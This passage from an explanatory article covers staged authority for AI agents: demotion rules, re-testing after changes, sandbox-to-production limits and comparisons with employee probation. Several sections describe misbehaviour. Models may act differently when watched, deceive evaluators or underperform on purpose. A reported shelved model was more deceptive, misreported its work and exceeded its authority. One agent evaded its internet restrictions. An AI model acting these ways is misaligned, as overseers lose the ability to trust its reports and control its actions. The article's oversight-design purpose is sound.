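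The demotion rule also needs people to keep checking. At L2 employees no longer review every refund, so the number of corrections can fall even if the agent gets worse. If they check 20 of every 100 refunds and the agent gets 15% wrong, they will find about three errors. Dividing by all 100 refunds gives an error rate of 3%, well under the demotion limit. The shop has to divide by the 20 refunds that someone checked. At that rate of checking, it has to wait for 500 refunds to get a sample of 100.

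When an agent is demoted from spot checks to full approval, employees have to review 200 refunds a day again, and they may have since been given other jobs. If the shop can't staff those reviews, it has to stop the agent and handle refunds by hand. It should plan for this before the first promotion.

### When evidence stops applying

Shajari distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies. A test result *e* supports an agent's authority at time *t* only if

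Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *Xₜ*),

where *Xₜ* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. In Shajari's example, a company tests a trading agent in calm markets and lets it trade alone. When the market is severely disrupted, the test result is still genuine, but it no longer says much about what the agent will do. The system then lowers the agent's trading limit, requires human approval or allows only recommendations, although nobody has changed the model. If new evidence supports it, the authority can return, but never above a ceiling that the company has set.

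The shop could record what each piece of evidence depends on, so that it doesn't have to repeat everything after every change:

| Change | What to measure again | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Every skill | Tests of the payment tool's limits |
| Edited prompt | Skills the edit could affect, and a sample of the others | Tests of tools and permissions |
| New tool | Tasks in which the agent could use it | Results on tasks where the agent can't use it |
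| Unusual requests, such as during a sale | The new kinds of request | Error rates on the old kinds |

It is hard to know what a change will affect. An edit that makes the agent friendlier may also make it more generous with refunds, so it is sensible to test a sample of tasks that seem unrelated to the change.

The schemes treat updates differently. AWS tests the agent again in a staging environment after any change to its prompt, configuration or tool definitions, but doesn't mention returning it to a lower level, so a new version could keep the authority granted for the old version's performance. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide based on workshops and interviews, recommends tying evidence to a specific configuration. It lists incidents and changes in scope, context, tools or authority as reasons to authorise an agent again.

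If every change voided all earlier evidence, few agents would finish probation. With two-week cycles, Bara's last promotion takes 16 weeks, so a team that edits its prompt every month would never reach it. A reasonable compromise is to run the old and new versions on the same cases, drop the agent one level, and restore its authority after a shorter trial if the results match.

Some changes to an agent are easy to overlook. In Weber and Taneja's scheme, human corrections go into a memory that guides later answers, so the agent changes a little within every window. Promotion can also change an agent. AWS hides forbidden tools from the agent, so it sees new tools when it leaves Probation. Its record comes from reading and listing data, which is poor evidence of how it will write data.

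Actions already waiting when an agent's limits change also need a rule. Suppose the agent queues a $90 refund, and the shop then lowers the agent's limit to $50 because of a new test result. Shajari gives each state of an agent's authority a version number and attaches the current number to every approved action. If the refund carries version 41 and the current version is 42, the payment tool rejects it, and the agent has to request it again under the new limit.

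In Shajari's software tests, the system reduced and restored authority as intended and rejected out-of-date actions before they reached the simulated broker. The tests covered only trading and didn't show what happens if a change arrives between the last check and the payment. The approach also can't respond to unreported changes, such as a model provider's silent update.

### From the sandbox to live work

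Sandbox results apply only partly to production, so they justify only a little live authority at first. AWS starts every agent with permission to read and list, whatever its test results. Bara puts an agent that is unproven at a task on the lowest level, however capable it is in general. The World Economic Forum advises companies to begin with work where mistakes have minor, reversible consequences.

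The shop can choose a starting limit it could afford even if the sandbox results were completely wrong. For example, it might let the agent pay up to $20 in store credit per ticket on at most 25 tickets a day. It could lose at most $500 a day, and it can cancel any unspent credit. It could then raise the limit to $50 and later allow $100 in cash, running a new trial each time because customers with expensive goods may argue harder or be more tempted to lie.

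### The comparison with an employee

Much of this resembles an employee's probation. A new cashier starts by handling small refunds, a supervisor checks the difficult ones, and the shop raises the refund limit as the cashier's record grows. The World Economic Forum compares an agent's introduction to a new employee's, but calls this a "structural comparison only", because agents have no clear legal status, moral responsibility or reputation to protect.

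Shajari makes a similar argument about why companies can trust employees with broad permissions. An employee who could approve a suspicious payment may hold back out of professional duty or fear of losing the job. A company can turn some of these safeguards into software, for example by requiring independent approval instead of relying on two colleagues to check each other. But it can't assume that an agent will notice an exceptional case and limit itself, so an agent needs tighter permissions than an employee with an equally good record.

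Passing probation also means less for an agent than for a human employee, because the agent may be running on a new model a few days later. One update can also change every copy at once. Suppose each of ten employees has an independent 5% chance of misunderstanding a new rule on gift returns. The chance that all ten get it wrong is about one in 10 trillion. With ten copies of one agent, it is 5%. The average number of workers who get it wrong is the same in both cases, but the agent's copies all get it wrong together. The World Economic Forum warns that a single weakness in a shared model can spread to all of a company's agents.

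Identical copies have advantages too. Ten copies that handle 100 tickets each provide 1,000 tickets of evidence about one agent, and a correction that works improves all ten copies. The shop can also run an agent through the same case hundreds of times or restore last month's version, which it can't do with a cashier. It can limit the risk of an update by applying it to one copy first.

Agents may work more carefully when they are being watched, as people often do around a supervisor. But a model may also recognise a test from signs its testers didn't notice, and act differently for reasons they don't expect. The World Economic Forum tells companies to account for possible deception during evaluation, and to treat deliberate underperformance, or attempts to influence what supervisors see, as early warnings.

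The shop can check for such a difference during the approval stage. It picks 5% of small refunds at random, pays them without approval and reviews them afterwards. The agent gets the same prompt and tools for both groups, and nobody tells it which refunds need approval. If the agent makes clearly more mistakes on the unapproved refunds, its record under supervision doesn't reliably predict how it will work alone. Detecting a small difference would take thousands of refunds, and the comparison fails if the agent can tell the two groups apart, for instance because approved payments take longer to confirm.

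### A release that tests stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work to users.

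Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in another respect by becoming less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A more persistent agent may complete more tasks but also exceed its authority more often, so a company that looked only at average success might have released the model. This is a good reason to set a separate safety limit, as AWS's scheme does.

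OpenAI disclosed much less about the tests. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but that the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name them. None of these three accounts gives a failure rate, the number of runs or the required score. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the difference was, whether it could have been chance, or whether OpenAI had set the standard before it saw the results. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, adds that the company gave no new release date.

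According to Mint, OpenAI said that the incident of 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training, involved a different model from the one in this decision.

The decision is evidence that test results can stop a company from releasing a model despite a strong commercial reason to do so. Holding the model back was easier than withdrawing one already in use, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. The decision is weaker evidence that the tests were accurate, since an unreleased model has no production record to compare with them. OpenAI could check the standard by counting how often earlier models that only just met it exceeded their authority after release.
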